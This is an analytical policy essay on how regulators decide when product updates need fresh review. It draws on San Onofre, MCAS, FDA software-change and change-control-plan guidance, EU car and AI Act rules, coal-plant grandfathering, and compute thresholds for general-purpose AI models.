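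In October 2015, the NRC's *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* found that Edison's decision not to seek an amendment was consistent with the rule, apart from a minor paperwork violation. That finding is less firm than it appears, because the agency chose not to do the further work that would have settled whether other gaps in the paperwork mattered.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General had examined the same question a year earlier and found that inspectors had missed weaknesses in Edison's evaluation in 2009. It said there was "no assurance" that they had been right to accept the evaluation. A former deputy regional administrator told investigators that the design was fundamentally flawed and that the NRC would not have approved it.

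That opinion was formed in hindsight. NRC reviewers might have found the error in the steam speeds, but they would probably have shared the industry's assumption about vibration. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries calculated that even a better model would have shown an adequate margin against the kind of vibration designers checked for. But it concedes that the more worrying numbers might have led it to add another support, which might have prevented the problem. An amendment would therefore have given San Onofre a better chance of avoiding the problem, but perhaps still not a very good one.

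### Questions for the reviewer of an AI change

An AI developer often has to decide, as Edison did, whether an update to its product needs review. A reviewer can't check every such decision, so it helps to know which ones deserve suspicion.

The reviewer should ask who classified the change and what they gain from the classification. Edison classified its own change, and a Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the description of MCAS. Developers may have to classify their own changes when there are thousands of them, but the reviewer can ask for the contract terms, specifications and sales promises that depend on the classification. A developer that has promised customers an update by a certain date, or a discount if a regulator delays it, has a reason to call the update minor. If a specification requires "no new approval", which isn't improper in itself, the reviewer should ask which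 alternatives the engineers rejected because of it.

Boeing described MCAS to the FAA by its resemblance to an existing system, calling it "an addition to Speed Trim." A more useful description would have stated what MCAS could do without a pilot's command, how far it could move the stabilizer, and what would happen if its sensor was wrong. If a developer describes a new AI agent as an extension of an existing assistant, the reviewer should ask what it can now do without a person's approval and which single faulty input could make it do harm. The developer should update its answers when the design changes and give the same version to everyone who relies on them. The FAA officials who set pilot training didn't know that MCAS had been made stronger, although the agency's test staff did.

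MCAS became about four times as powerful during a single project, but Boeing didn't change its hazard rating. The NRC Office of the Inspector General recorded that NRC staff found many changes to San Onofre's steam generators, made by the owner over 25 years, that the safety report didn't show. Even when the report is accurate, small losses can add up, as they can along a chain of predicates. A reviewer should therefore compare an AI system with the last version that went through a full review, as well as with the previous release.

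## Deciding which software updates count, and approving them in advance

American medical device software already undergoes a comparison of this kind. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells a maker to compare every new version with the one the agency last cleared. If the changes since then could together significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the maker should file a new 510(k), the submission based on comparison with a predicate. The guidance isn't binding, but it interprets a regulation that is. This approach suits software that changes a few times a year better than it suits AI, because a developer can retrain a model every week. Regulators have responded by letting makers get some changes approved in advance.

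### FDA's questions about a software change

The maker first asks whether it intends the change to significantly affect safety or effectiveness, for example because the device has injured patients. If so, it will probably need a new 510(k), even though the change is meant as an improvement. Otherwise it works through these questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, it probably needs no submission.
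2. Does the change only bring the software back to the specification that FDA last cleared? If so, it probably needs no submission.
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't already control? If so, the maker should submit.
4. Does the change add or alter a safeguard that is necessary to prevent serious harm? If so, the maker should submit.
5. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the maker should submit.

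A maker that gets through all five without having to submit a 510(k) should still consider a few special cases. For example, a complete rewrite of the main algorithm may need a 510(k) even if the maker claims the same performance as before.

If the maker decides that a change doesn't need a new 510(k), it writes down its analysis and keeps it on file. FDA doesn't receive this record, though its inspectors can ask for it. The maker classifies its own change, as Edison did at San Onofre. FDA may learn of the change later, because the next 510(k) should describe earlier changes that would have appeared in the original submission.

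In two of FDA's examples, the maker of a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree wants to reduce false stops. If the maker lets the instrument travel further before the robot stops, it should submit the change for review. If it calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the old limit, a record of the change is probably enough. This distinction is sensible because only the first change weakens the safeguard.

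The requirement is harder to defend in another example, where the maker of an infusion pump replaces its single alarm for a blocked tube with two, so that the nurse knows which side of the pump the blockage is on. FDA would expect a new 510(k) because the alarm protects patients from serious harm. FDA has a reason to review the change, since a fault in the new code could silence the alarm, but a competitor that keeps its less specific alarm has nothing to submit. The regulation covers significant effects, good or bad, so makers have the same reason to avoid improvements as in the invented example of the two redesigns.

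### Why makers locked their models

FDA also gives the example of an algorithm that warns intensive care staff of life-threatening heart rhythms. The maker should submit a new 510(k) if it changes how many of these rhythms the algorithm catches or how often it raises a false alarm. If a model kept learning after release, both rates could change every day. A 510(k) review takes months, so waiting for clearance each time would be impractical.

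Makers instead locked their models, stopping the learning before release. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing adaptive medical AI, describes AI devices on the market as generally locked.

Makers have reasons besides the rule to lock a model. A locked model will give the same answer to the same scan next month, which makes it easier to test and makes its mistakes easier to investigate. A model that learns from its users can also learn their errors. But a locked model can become less accurate when a hospital buys new scanners or begins to treat different patients. *AEGIS* points out that FDA's database of adverse events doesn't capture this gradual decline, because it isn't a reportable event. A maker may need a review to retrain its model, even though it might not need one to leave the model in use as its accuracy declines.

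### Software updates for cars

UN Regulation 156, which has applied to new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires an authority to certify the manufacturer's software update management system, the documented process by which the firm plans, tests, delivers and records updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must work out whether each update affects a system covered by the vehicle's type approval, adds or alters a function, or affects anything else the car needs to drive safely.

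A software identification number, formally called an RXSWIN, links a car's software to its approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so the software relevant to steering approval under Regulation 79 has an R79SWIN. An inspector can usually read the number through the car's diagnostic port and check it against the approval. The manufacturer must change the number if an update leads to an extended or new approval, but can keep it for other updates. An unchanged number therefore shows only that the manufacturer thinks the approval still holds. To check this, an authority has to look at the manufacturer's register, which lists the software versions behind each number before and after an update.

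An update reopens type approval if it changes the technical performance or the documents the approval is based on. The manufacturer must then notify the authority, which can accept that the vehicle still complies or ask for further tests. For example, the manufacturer would have to report a change in how hard the car steers to stay in its lane, but not new icons on the map.

This gives manufacturers a reason to put the approved functions in separate modules, so they can update everything else freely. FDA considers modular software less likely to develop faults in unexpected places, so a design that avoids re-review this way may well be safer, if the modules really are separate.

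### Substantial modification under the AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, or alters the purpose for which it was assessed. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial modifications.

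*Recital 128*, explanatory text published by the European Commission, is broader than Article 3(23). It calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a change of operating system, while the article covers only changes by which compliance "is affected". A provider that follows the recital would have to reassess before knowing whether the change had made anything worse. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but can't use them to override its articles, so the narrower wording should prevail.

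The new assessment may not require repeating every test. Under the Commission's general guide to product rules, makers needn't repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification doesn't affect. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) cites this guide. Daniel Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

The Act also covers changes by customers. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. The same happens if a customer gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then has to help by giving information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. But CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the original provider about the modification.

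It can be unclear when an update has been released. Developers often send a new version to a random share of users and compare its results with those of the old version. CERRE points out that an authority could treat this test as research and development or as deployment of a modified system, which could require a new assessment.

*Article 96* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. They were forthcoming when CERRE wrote in June 2026 and had apparently not appeared by early December. The 2026 amendment set no deadline for them, though it set one of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety law. CERRE wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and don't count as substantial modifications, as EU medical device regulators have done for software. FDA's paired examples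 of the surgical robot would be a good model because they show how a small difference in a change can alter the answer.

### A hiring tool that keeps changing

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its personnel department then uses the system to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, CERRE considers them likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

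CERRE also describes smaller changes without deciding whether they count. The last column of the table suggests what the vendor could have settled in its first assessment.

| Change | Who makes it | Why it might count | What the first assessment could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for all the company's jobs | Retailer | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | Which kinds of job the vendor tested |
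| Retraining on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | How far results for any group may move |
| New scoring weights and a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Different people reach the shortlist | Which range of settings is acceptable |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model | Vendor | Accuracy changes significantly | Which tests a replacement must pass |

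The retraining is the most routine of these changes, yet it could do more harm than a new operating system. If the retailer hired few women last year, a model retrained on those decisions may rank women lower, even though its code and stated purpose have not changed. An authority that judged updates by how much of the software had changed would miss this, so it needs to compare the results for each group before and after retraining.

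The new weights involve no retraining. The retailer uses the vendor's settings page and may reasonably assume that any setting it offers is allowed. If the vendor tested only the default, the retailer could become a provider by changing a setting. The vendor can prevent this by testing the whole range or locking the settings it hasn't tested.

Replacing the model is the hardest change to plan for, because the vendor can't know how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. The vendor can still commit to a set of test applications and the results a replacement must achieve. But a new model may fail in ways the tests weren't designed to find, so passing them is weaker evidence for the replacement than it was for the original.

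All of this depends on having an assessed version to compare with. If recruiters use a general-purpose assistant to compare candidates, nobody may have assessed it for hiring, and CERRE says it is unclear whether the recruiters' employer has become the provider of a high-risk system.

### A permitted update that makes another system worse

CERRE's second case is a hospital that uses four high-risk systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B takes that rating into account when suggesting an anaesthetic dose. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and raises the alarm sooner for those whom A rated as high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

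The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on more recent patients, which makes it more accurate for the elderly. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. Suppose the old version overrated the risk for many elderly patients. After the update, an 80-year-old who was rated high-risk no longer is, so System C raises the alarm later for her. C's vendor had tested it on patients sorted by the old version of A. Although C hasn't changed, it may now miss some patients it would have caught before.

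Each vendor can truthfully say that its own system complies, but CERRE leaves open who should be responsible for the combination. FDA at least raises the problem beforehand by asking makers who plan updates how they will test software whose output affects other devices. A vendor could be required to warn customers before it changes what a score means. The hospital, which may be the only party with access to all four systems, could then run old patient records through the whole chain before accepting the update.

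### What a change plan must contain

In a 2019 discussion paper, FDA proposed letting makers describe future changes to a product and have them reviewed along with it. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. FDA calls the document describing these changes a predetermined change control plan. It covers changes that would otherwise need a new submission, so a maker doesn't need a plan for changes it could just record on file.

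FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists a limited number of specific changes. It states how often it will make them, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
- **A modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and inform users. It sets the pass mark in advance and commits itself not to release a version that fails.
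- **An impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, considers how the changes affect one another, and describes their cumulative effect.

FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* cautions that an authorised plan is not blanket permission for a device to learn by itself, take on new uses or receive any new model its maker chooses. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) describes plans in much the same way and limits them to changes within the original intended use.

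FDA illustrates the limits of advance approval with software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity doesn't fall more than a set margin below the original version's. If the retrained model passes, the maker can release it without asking FDA. In a second scenario, the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

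The maker also has to test in the way it promised. In another of FDA's scenarios, a firm retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the retraining, but the firm can't follow the test protocol and has to judge the results against a different reference standard. It needs a new submission, however good the results are. Otherwise, a maker could choose its test after seeing the results, and could probably find one that the new version passed.

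*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease. The makers updated the model under a plan that FDA had authorised with the original device. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The makers also checked that it did no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

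The law also limits how much such changes can affect other products. A maker that cites a predicate with a plan must compare its device with the version FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. If those changes make the predicate worse, they don't automatically lower the standard for the next firm. The updated version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later submission.

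### How many makers use plans

Most AI devices don't have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). In a research letter published in *JAMA Health Forum* in May 2026, Patryk Dabek and colleagues identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, and only 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*).

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a much higher share for 2024, when 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7 per cent, had plans. The two counts are hard to reconcile because, if the larger sample includes the smaller one, the other 626 devices had only 15 plans between them. That would be odd, since FDA finalised its guidance at the end of 2024. The researchers probably counted plans differently. On either count, at least five in six devices had no plan.

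Dabek and colleagues call this a missed opportunity and say the barriers remain unidentified. Part of the explanation may be that a plan is worthwhile only if the maker expects to make several significant changes. A firm planning one update might prefer to file a 510(k) for it. Some makers may also be content to sell a locked model for years. The study can't show whether a firm found the process too difficult or never wanted to retrain.

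The researchers also looked at what the public can learn about the 43 plans:

| Reported publicly | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How the maker will notify users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

More than a quarter of the plans therefore lacked at least one element in their public versions. FDA presumably saw more than it published, so this doesn't show that the full plans were incomplete. But a hospital that wants to know how its software may change has to rely on the public version. Where the researchers found arrangements for notifying users, 70 per cent involved changes to the labelling or instructions, which a radiologist may never reread. Only 33 per cent used a notice in the software, and 30 per cent used direct correspondence.

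### Writing the plan broadly, or leaving updates out

A provider can avoid later reviews by describing future changes as broadly as possible in its first assessment. CERRE calls this a strategic choice, and it affects who does the work. If the vendor of the hiring tool tests a wide range of scoring weights, the retailer can adjust them freely. If the vendor tests only one setting, its assessment costs less and the retailer takes the risk. A broad assessment is useful when tests support it, but not when the vendor has merely written that it may "retrain on relevant data".

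The AI Act does little to restrict how a provider describes planned changes to its system. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the regulation doesn't specify how much detail the description needs. The provider of a hiring tool also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to accept the description before the product goes on sale. A market surveillance authority might object later, after the provider has made several updates under that description.

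FDA reviews the plan first and asks that it include only a limited number of changes that the maker can describe and test. A reviewer in Europe could apply a similar standard by asking the provider which test result would stop the release of each planned change. If the provider can't name one, the assessment hasn't really covered that change.

But a strict standard gives makers a reason to leave useful updates out. Every change on the list needs its own data, tests and pass mark, and a weak item may bring questions from FDA. The agency can still authorise the device if the maker withdraws the plan, but the maker may prefer to list two easy updates and omit a third that would help patients more. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the two listed updates without another submission. The third needs a full submission, so engineers will tend to work on the listed updates instead.

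For the intensive care software, earlier warnings might save more lives than fewer false alarms would, but the maker can release only the reduction in false alarms straight away. FDA is right not to accept the predictions untested. But it could reduce the delay by letting makers add a single change to an existing plan and reviewing only that change. The guidance partly does this, since FDA intends to focus on the modified plan when the device itself has hardly changed.

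### How permitted retraining adds up

A plan that limits the decline from each update can still allow a large decline over several updates. As an invented example, suppose the maker of the intensive care software retrains it every three months to reduce false alarms. The plan allows the share of emergencies each version detects to be up to 2 percentage points lower than the previous version's.

| Version | Emergencies caught | False alarms per day | Change from last version | Change from original |
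|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | 40 | – | – |
| First retraining | 88.5% | 34 | −1.5 points | −1.5 points |
| Second | 87.0% | 29 | −1.5 points | −3.0 points |
| Third | 85.5% | 25 | −1.5 points | −4.5 points |
| Fourth | 84.0% | 21 | −1.5 points | −6.0 points |

Every update stays within the limit, and nurses may welcome each one because the alarm goes off less often. But after a year the software misses 160 of every 1,000 emergencies, up from 100 for the original. A chain of predicate devices would take years to get that much worse. If the limit were measured from the original, the maker could release the first retrained version but not the second.

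Comparing a new version only with the original can also hide a decline since the last update. Suppose that early updates raise the share of emergencies caught from 90 to 95 per cent, and a later one lowers it to 89. The latest version passes because it is only 1 point below the original, but it misses 110 emergencies in 1,000 where the previous version missed 50. A plan therefore needs to limit how far a new version can fall below the original and how far it can fall below the previous version. FDA asks makers to test a new version against both.

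The version that updates are compared with can also change. Suppose the maker releases the first retrained version, at 88.5 per cent, and then files a 510(k) for an unrelated feature. Once FDA clears that version, it may become the new reference point, and the second retrained version is within 2 points of it. FDA doesn't intend to re-review changes made properly under a plan, although it does look at current performance and compare the device with a predicate. The plan could close this gap by setting a fixed minimum, such as 88 per cent, that stays in force after later clearances.

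The AI Act defines substantial modification as "a change" and doesn't specify how to treat a series of changes. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates have together amounted to a substantial modification, though it worries about the burden. If the provider has kept the original version, running both versions on the same cases takes little effort. Finding fresh cases takes more, and they are needed because developers who test against the same ones every quarter gradually learn what is in them.

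## Exempting older systems until their design changes

A regulator can't compare an update with the last assessed version if nobody ever assessed the product. This often happens when a new law takes effect, because lawmakers tend to exempt products already on the market, usually for as long as their design stays the same. The maker can then keep the exemption by leaving the design unchanged, even if it knows how to make the product safer.

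Stavins (2005), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, attributes the appeal of exempting older products to efficiency, fairness and politics. Altering an existing product often costs more than building a new one to the same standard. Exempting it can also seem fair because its owner paid for it under the old rules, and the owner is less likely to fight a law that exempts it. Lawmakers expect new products to replace old ones as they wear out.

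A strict standard that applies only to new products makes replacement more expensive, so owners keep their old products longer. To prevent this, lawmakers often end the exemption when an owner substantially upgrades an old product, but that gives the owner a reason not to upgrade it. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, give the example of American homeowners who may plan renovations to keep enough of the old structure to avoid the standards for new homes.

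### What ends a power plant's exemption

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 led to emission limits for new power plants but exempted existing ones. In 1977 Congress added New Source Review, which requires a permit to build a new plant or make a major modification to an old one. For a coal plant, getting a permit effectively meant installing a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. In *Still your grandfather's boiler*, Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022) cite an official estimate that fitting a scrubber to a 100-megawatt boiler costs $25 million to $150 million. Between 2002 and 2014, permits for new coal boilers took 16 months on average.

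Lawmakers in 1977 assumed that the old plants would close after about 30 years. More than 40 per cent of the coal boilers running that year were still running in 2018.

An owner can carry out routine maintenance without losing the exemption, but not a major modification that significantly increases emissions. Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy repaired or replaced 29 old boilers at eight plants, according to Legal Planet's *EPA's Return to Bush-Era Clean Air Act Reforms* (2019). The work let the plants run for more hours. Duke argued that the work was not a modification, because the boilers emitted no more per hour than before. But a boiler that runs 7,000 hours a year instead of 5,000 emits 40 per cent more at the same hourly rate. In 2007 the Supreme Court rejected Duke's argument that regulators had to measure emissions increases by the hourly rate.

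In 2000 Detroit Edison proposed to replace failing turbine blades with a more efficient type. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ruled that the replacement would trigger a review, and the company eventually agreed to hold the plant's output at its earlier level. Critics thought the EPA was discouraging efficiency, but the agency had some reason for concern, since a plant that is cheaper to run may run more and pollute more in total.

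Reitze (2011), in *New Source Review*, criticises the programme for vague requirements and unpredictable enforcement. In 2003 the EPA tried to clarify which replacements needed review by treating them as routine if a year's replacements cost no more than a fifth of the plant's capital cost. In principle, an owner could have rebuilt a whole plant in five years without a review. A federal court struck the rule down in 2006.

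### How owners responded

List, McHone and Millimet (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and 2,200 about closing them in New York State from 1980 to 1990. They compared counties that met federal air quality standards with counties that didn't, where a review usually costs more. Plants in the counties with dirtier air were less likely to be modified, but the review programme did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants.

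Such counties also differ in other ways, such as how much industry they have. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, instead used a change in enforcement. In 1998 the EPA began asking utilities about past work on their plants, and in November 1999 the government sued seven companies and the Tennessee Valley Authority over projects going back 15 to 20 years. Plants without scrubbers suddenly had much more to lose from an upgrade. The comparison group was plants that already had scrubbers, since the change put them at little risk.

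Bushnell and Wolfram found that the stricter enforcement reduced capital investment at the vulnerable plants but had no discernible effect on emissions. Their 2006 draft estimated that capital spending fell by 6.1 per cent between 1998 and 2002. That estimate is fragile because it came from one version of the analysis, and simpler comparisons showed no clear effect. The finding on fuel efficiency is firmer. The draft's estimates ruled out a loss of even 1 per cent, which undermines the industry's warnings that enforcement was making plants wasteful. However, five years may have been too short for neglected equipment to perform worse.

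Bialek and colleagues seem to disagree about emissions. They estimate that an exempt boiler ran for about 800 more hours a year than it would have under New Source Review, and was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive each year. If an extra 1.5 per cent of boilers had closed each year, more than a third would have closed within 30 years. They calculate that in 1998 the exemption added 1.6 million tons of sulphur dioxide to what would otherwise have been 3.6 million, causing $65 billion of damage.

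The two results are compatible because the studies measured different effects. Bushnell and Wolfram measured the effect of enforcing the modification trigger more strictly at plants that were already exempt, while Bialek and colleagues measured the effect of the exemption itself. Bialek and colleagues' dollar figure is a rough calculation, and old boilers differ from new ones in ways that are hard to adjust for. But together the studies suggest that most of the harm came from letting old plants keep running without scrubbers, and less from owners skipping upgrades to keep the exemption. A lawmaker worried about old products should therefore consider how long an exemption lasts at least as carefully as what ends it.

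Other laws can also limit the damage. Bialek and colleagues found a smaller effect in areas with strict state rules on sulphur dioxide, many of which applied to old boilers too.

### Medical devices in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since 26 May 2021, but Article 120 lets makers keep selling devices certified under the older directives until 31 December 2027 or, for most lower-risk devices, 31 December 2028. The device must still meet the old requirements, and the maker can't significantly change its design or intended purpose. A significantly changed device needs certification under the new regulation before the maker can sell it.

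The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023) gives examples of changes to software. The group represents national authorities, and its guidance isn't binding.

| Keeps the exemption | Ends the exemption |
|---|---|
| Correcting an error to restore the original specification | Changing an algorithm in a way that affects how the device works and may alter diagnosis or therapy |
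| Installing a security update | Replacing a required user input with automatic control |
| Updating a standard operating system | Moving to a new operating system version that requires changes to the device's own software |
| Adding a language to the user interface | Presenting medical data in a new format or unit |
| Switching off a feature that doesn't interact with others | Adding a medical feature that may change the diagnosis |

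A system keeps its exemption after the changes on the left only if they don't worsen the balance of risk and benefit. The changes on the right end the exemption even if they are improvements. If a maker retrains its software to find more tumours, some patients will get a different diagnosis, so the exemption would probably end. The guidance's flowchart is stricter still, since its test is whether an algorithm has changed at all.

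A maker can restrict a device's purpose without losing the exemption. If the software works badly on children, the maker can stop offering it for them and keep the old certificate, but retraining it to work well on them would probably require a new certificate. Whether patients benefit from the restriction depends on what doctors use instead, as with the radiology tools that makers narrowed for the American market.

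The guidance makes an exception for repairs. If a national authority has assessed and accepted a corrective action, the change doesn't count as significant, even if it alters the design or the intended purpose. The maker still has to tell its notified body. This removes much of the reason to leave a known fault in place, because the maker can fix it and keep selling the device. The exception helps less with improvements to a device that nobody considers faulty.

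### What Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts

The AI Act's exemption is more generous. Under Article 111(2), which the European Union amended in July 2026, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk requirements take effect is exempt from the Act unless its design later changes significantly. The cut-off is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in separately regulated products. It was originally 2 August 2026, so by postponing the requirements the EU gave providers 16 or 24 more months to bring exempt systems to market.

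Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption has no end date for other systems, but the Act's bans on practices such as social scoring still apply to them.

Recital 39 of the amendment explains that the exemption also covers later copies. If a provider lawfully put at least one unit on the market before the cut-off, it can go on selling units of the same type and model without further certification. This is sensible for a lift manufacturer, which would otherwise have to assess the five-hundredth copy of a lift it was already selling. The rule is harder to apply to online software, because one running copy may serve every customer and the provider may alter it every week. The amendment doesn't specify when an update turns the software into a different model.

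The rule depends on the date of the first unit, not on how mature the product was by then. Providers therefore have a reason to release early and change little afterwards. An authority could check whether a system is exempt by asking for proof of the first sale and a dated copy of the software. But providers of exempt systems apparently don't have to register them, so the authority may not know whom to ask.

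Recital 39 is also inconsistent about which changes end the exemption. One sentence protects later units only "as long as the design" remains unchanged, while another ends the exemption after a "significant change". Article 111(2) requires a significant change for the exemption to end, and it should prevail over a recital. A minor correction should therefore not end the exemption.

Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, the test for systems that have already passed an assessment. That test fits exempt systems awkwardly because they have had no first assessment and don't have to meet the high-risk requirements.

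### A hiring system released in November 2027

Suppose that on 15 November 2027 a firm sells its first licence for a system that ranks job applicants. The high-risk requirements for hiring begin on 2 December, but the system is exempt. During 2028 the firm sells the same version to 40 more private employers, and those copies are exempt too.

In March 2029 the firm discovers that the system shortlists 40 per cent of applicants from the ethnic majority but only 30 per cent of equally qualified applicants from minorities, largely because it undervalues foreign diplomas. If 5,000 qualified minority applicants apply each year, about 500 miss a shortlist they would otherwise have made. The firm considers five repairs. The assessments in the table are a reading of Article 111(2), informed by the medical device guidance, which has no legal force for hiring software but interprets very similar wording.

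| Repair | Effect on the exemption | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a table that misreads some foreign diplomas | Probably keeps it | Whether the table really departed from the original specification |
| Warn employers to check foreign diplomas themselves | Probably keeps it | Whether instructions to users are part of the design |
| Give diplomas less weight in the score | Could go either way | Whether a small edit is significant if it changes who is shortlisted |
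| Retrain the same model on corrected data | Probably ends it | Whether "design" includes what a model has learned or only its structure |
| Replace the model and the ranking method | Almost certainly ends it | Very little |

If the faulty table causes a fifth of the gap, correcting it would help about 100 applicants a year. Retraining might help nearly all 500, but the firm would probably have to meet every high-risk requirement, including documentation, risk management and a conformity assessment. The warning is easy to add, but recruiters in the experiment described earlier mostly followed a biased system's preferences.

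The firm might retrain the system anyway. European discrimination law applies to employers even if their software is exempt, and an employer that learns of the defect may stop using the system. If the firm had designed the system for city governments, it would have to comply by August 2030 regardless, so avoiding the repair would delay the work by only about 17 months.

To test a repair, the firm needs data on applicants' ethnic origin, which data protection law restricts. The 2026 amendment lets providers use such data to correct bias, under strict conditions. But under Article 111(2) the Act doesn't apply to an exempt system until its design changes significantly, so it is unclear whether the firm could rely on that permission before then. The amendment's stated aim of making bias correction easier suggests that the firm could.

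A firm loses the exemption if it repairs a serious fairness defect in its system and keeps it if it does nothing, although a system with such a defect is arguably the kind that ought to lose it. The AI Act has no counterpart to the medical rule on corrective actions. The Commission could propose one that lets a provider keep the exemption when it releases a repair that an authority has accepted.

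### The case for the exemption

A provider that sold a lawful product in 2026 could not have known exactly what the law would require in 2028, because the technical standards were late. Some duties are also hard to meet retroactively. A firm may no longer have records of how it chose its training data three years earlier, and it can't recreate them honestly.

Customers also benefit from legal certainty. Without the exemption, an employer that built its recruitment around a system could lose it on a fixed day, perhaps because a small vendor couldn't afford the assessment. The employer might then switch to something better, or go back to having a manager skim hundreds of applications. The exemption also gave firms already on the market less reason to oppose the Act.

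These are good reasons for a transition period, but weaker ones for an exemption with no end date. By 2035 a provider will have had enough time to read the standards and collect new records. The EU set end dates for medical devices and for AI used by public authorities, and the American coal plants show how long owners may wait without one.

Software probably won't last as long as a coal boiler, because customers expect updates and competitors release better models. Few firms will be able to sell an unchanged hiring system for ten years, so the exemption may disappear from most of the market even without a deadline. It will tend to last longest for systems whose makers face the least commercial pressure to improve them. Job applicants can't apply that pressure because they don't choose the software that ranks them.

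## Setting a training-compute threshold for AI models

The AI Act classifies software that ranks job applicants as high-risk because of its purpose. Classifying by purpose works badly for a general-purpose AI model, which one customer may use to write emails and another to look for security holes in software. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States therefore select these models by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

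### Why lawmakers count computation

A developer trains a language model by having it predict the next piece of a text and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the prediction better. Predictions improve in a fairly regular way as developers use more computation, and researchers call these patterns scaling laws.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, list the practical advantages of measuring training compute. A developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can check the estimate against hardware records without learning how the model works. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms.

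They also consider the measure hard to get around. Chrysler could make a seat removable without making the car worse, but a developer that just trains for less time usually gets a weaker model. This argument fails if the developer can get the same abilities from less computation.

| Law | Threshold | Legal effect | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ | Suggests that a model is general-purpose, if it generates language, images or video | Computation that directly adjusts the model |
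| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption that the model poses "systemic risk" | Nearly everything that adds to the model's abilities |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Makes it a "frontier model" | The original training, fine-tuning and other material modifications |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Same | Follows California's definition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same | The original training and material modifications |

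The two EU counting rules come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding but describe how the Commission will enforce the Act. For the higher threshold, developers must count the computation they use for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material, and for generating unpublished training data. They can leave out computation for safety tests, failed experiments and the training of reward models, which grade another model's answers during that model's training.

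The provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, but it can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact are equivalent. Staying below 10²⁵ therefore doesn't guarantee a lighter regime.

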